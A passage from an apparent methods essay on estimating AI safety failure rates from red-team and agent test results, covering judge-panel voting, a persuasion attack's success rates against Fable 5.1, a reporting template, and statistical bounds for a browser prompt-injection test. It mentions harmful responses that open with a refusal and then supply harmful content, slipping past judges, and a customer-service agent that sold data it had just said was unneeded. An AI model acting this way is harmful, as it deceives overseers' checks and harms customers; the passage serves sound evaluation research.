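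Franco's panel can remove false alarms but can't recover failures that the first judge missed. In the persuasion test, about 61 of Fable 5's responses reached the panel, and nobody rechecked the more than 7,700 others. If 1% of those contained a failure, the true rate would be 1.4% instead of 0.42%. The measured rate also depends on the panel's voting rule. For Fable 5.1, the rate over both methods is 9.9% if one vote is enough, 8.2% if it takes four and 4.1% if the panel must be unanimous.

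Franco also found an example of the judging problem discussed earlier while manually checking responses from Fable 5.1 that the whole panel had judged harmful. About a fifth of them began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening would pass most of these. Franco acknowledges that no one has audited the main results by hand at scale.

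### What a report needs to include

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, to be completed for each model and category of harm. Developers already have the information for most of the entries. Seven facts matter most for estimating the residual failure rate, and the table applies them to Anthropic's clean browser result.

| Fact | Why a reader needs it | Browser test with safeguards |
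|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | To know what the sample size counts | One attempt, with ten per scenario |
| Exact counts | To calculate a bound | 0 of 1,100 attempts |
| Families and their sizes | To see which tests may share a cause | 110 scenarios, but no grouping by attack idea |
| Correlation, or a limit on it | To adjust the bound for families | About 0.19 to 0.69, inferred from the unprotected test |
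| Success rate against a system known to be unsafe | To judge whether the tests could have found failures | 2.6% against the unprotected system |
| Judge error | To allow for missed failures | No error rate for the checking program |
| Prior | To turn the result into a probability | None stated |

Kaur's template covers most of these but has no entry for the judge's error rate. It also uses the same symbol for the number of responses per prompt and for the family size in the formula for effective sample size. A developer who followed the template literally could adjust for repeated responses and forget about shared templates. Separate entries for the two would prevent this.

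Developers should report the prior and the test counts separately, so that a reader who disagrees with the prior can redo the calculation. With the range of correlations above, a uniform prior gives upper bounds of about 0.5% to 1.3% for the browser test, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.3% to 0.9%. Kaur also asks developers to say when they suspect that a failure rate is too low for any affordable test to detect.

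### Are exact figures falsely precise?

A critic could object that all this detail makes weak evidence look rigorous. The testers picked the 110 browser scenarios rather than drawing them at random from the situations that Claude's users will meet, and they made sure that the agent always encountered the attack. An upper bound of 0.27% sounds like a real-world measurement, although the choice of scenarios was largely arbitrary.

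*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) answers part of this objection by separating claims about a test suite, which cover only what happened in those tests, from claims about risk. A claim about risk gives an upper limit on a failure rate and must name the distribution of uses to which it applies. A published set of test runs doesn't supply that distribution.

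Huang illustrates the difference with 456 runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company, four on each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. The upper bound on its violation rate is 0.66% if all the runs are independent and 2.6% if only the tasks are independent. Huang accepts the result as a fact about the test suite, but not as evidence that the violation rate is this low in deployment.

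Another danger is estimating a failure rate precisely for the wrong rule. The agent also had to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and it did so in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one of those runs, it saw that the customer had plenty of data left, said so, and sold the extra data anyway. The count of zero violations was correct for the rule as written, but it left out the unneeded sale, which is the failure the customer would have cared about.

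Published counts let readers adapt the results to their own situation, and withholding them would not solve either problem. Franco's persuasion attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 7.6% of all requests, but on 15.7% of requests about economic and other crime and 1.0% of those about privacy. An operator who expects 90% of attacks to concern privacy and the rest to concern crime can estimate a rate of about 2.5%. This estimate assumes that real attackers would succeed as often as Franco's attack did in each category, but the operator can state that assumption and test it.

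The objection is right, however, that a test bound shouldn't be presented as a deployment failure rate. Without a random sample from real use, the bound holds only for future attacks that come from the same source as the tested ones. A developer who can't describe that source should publish the counts without a bound.
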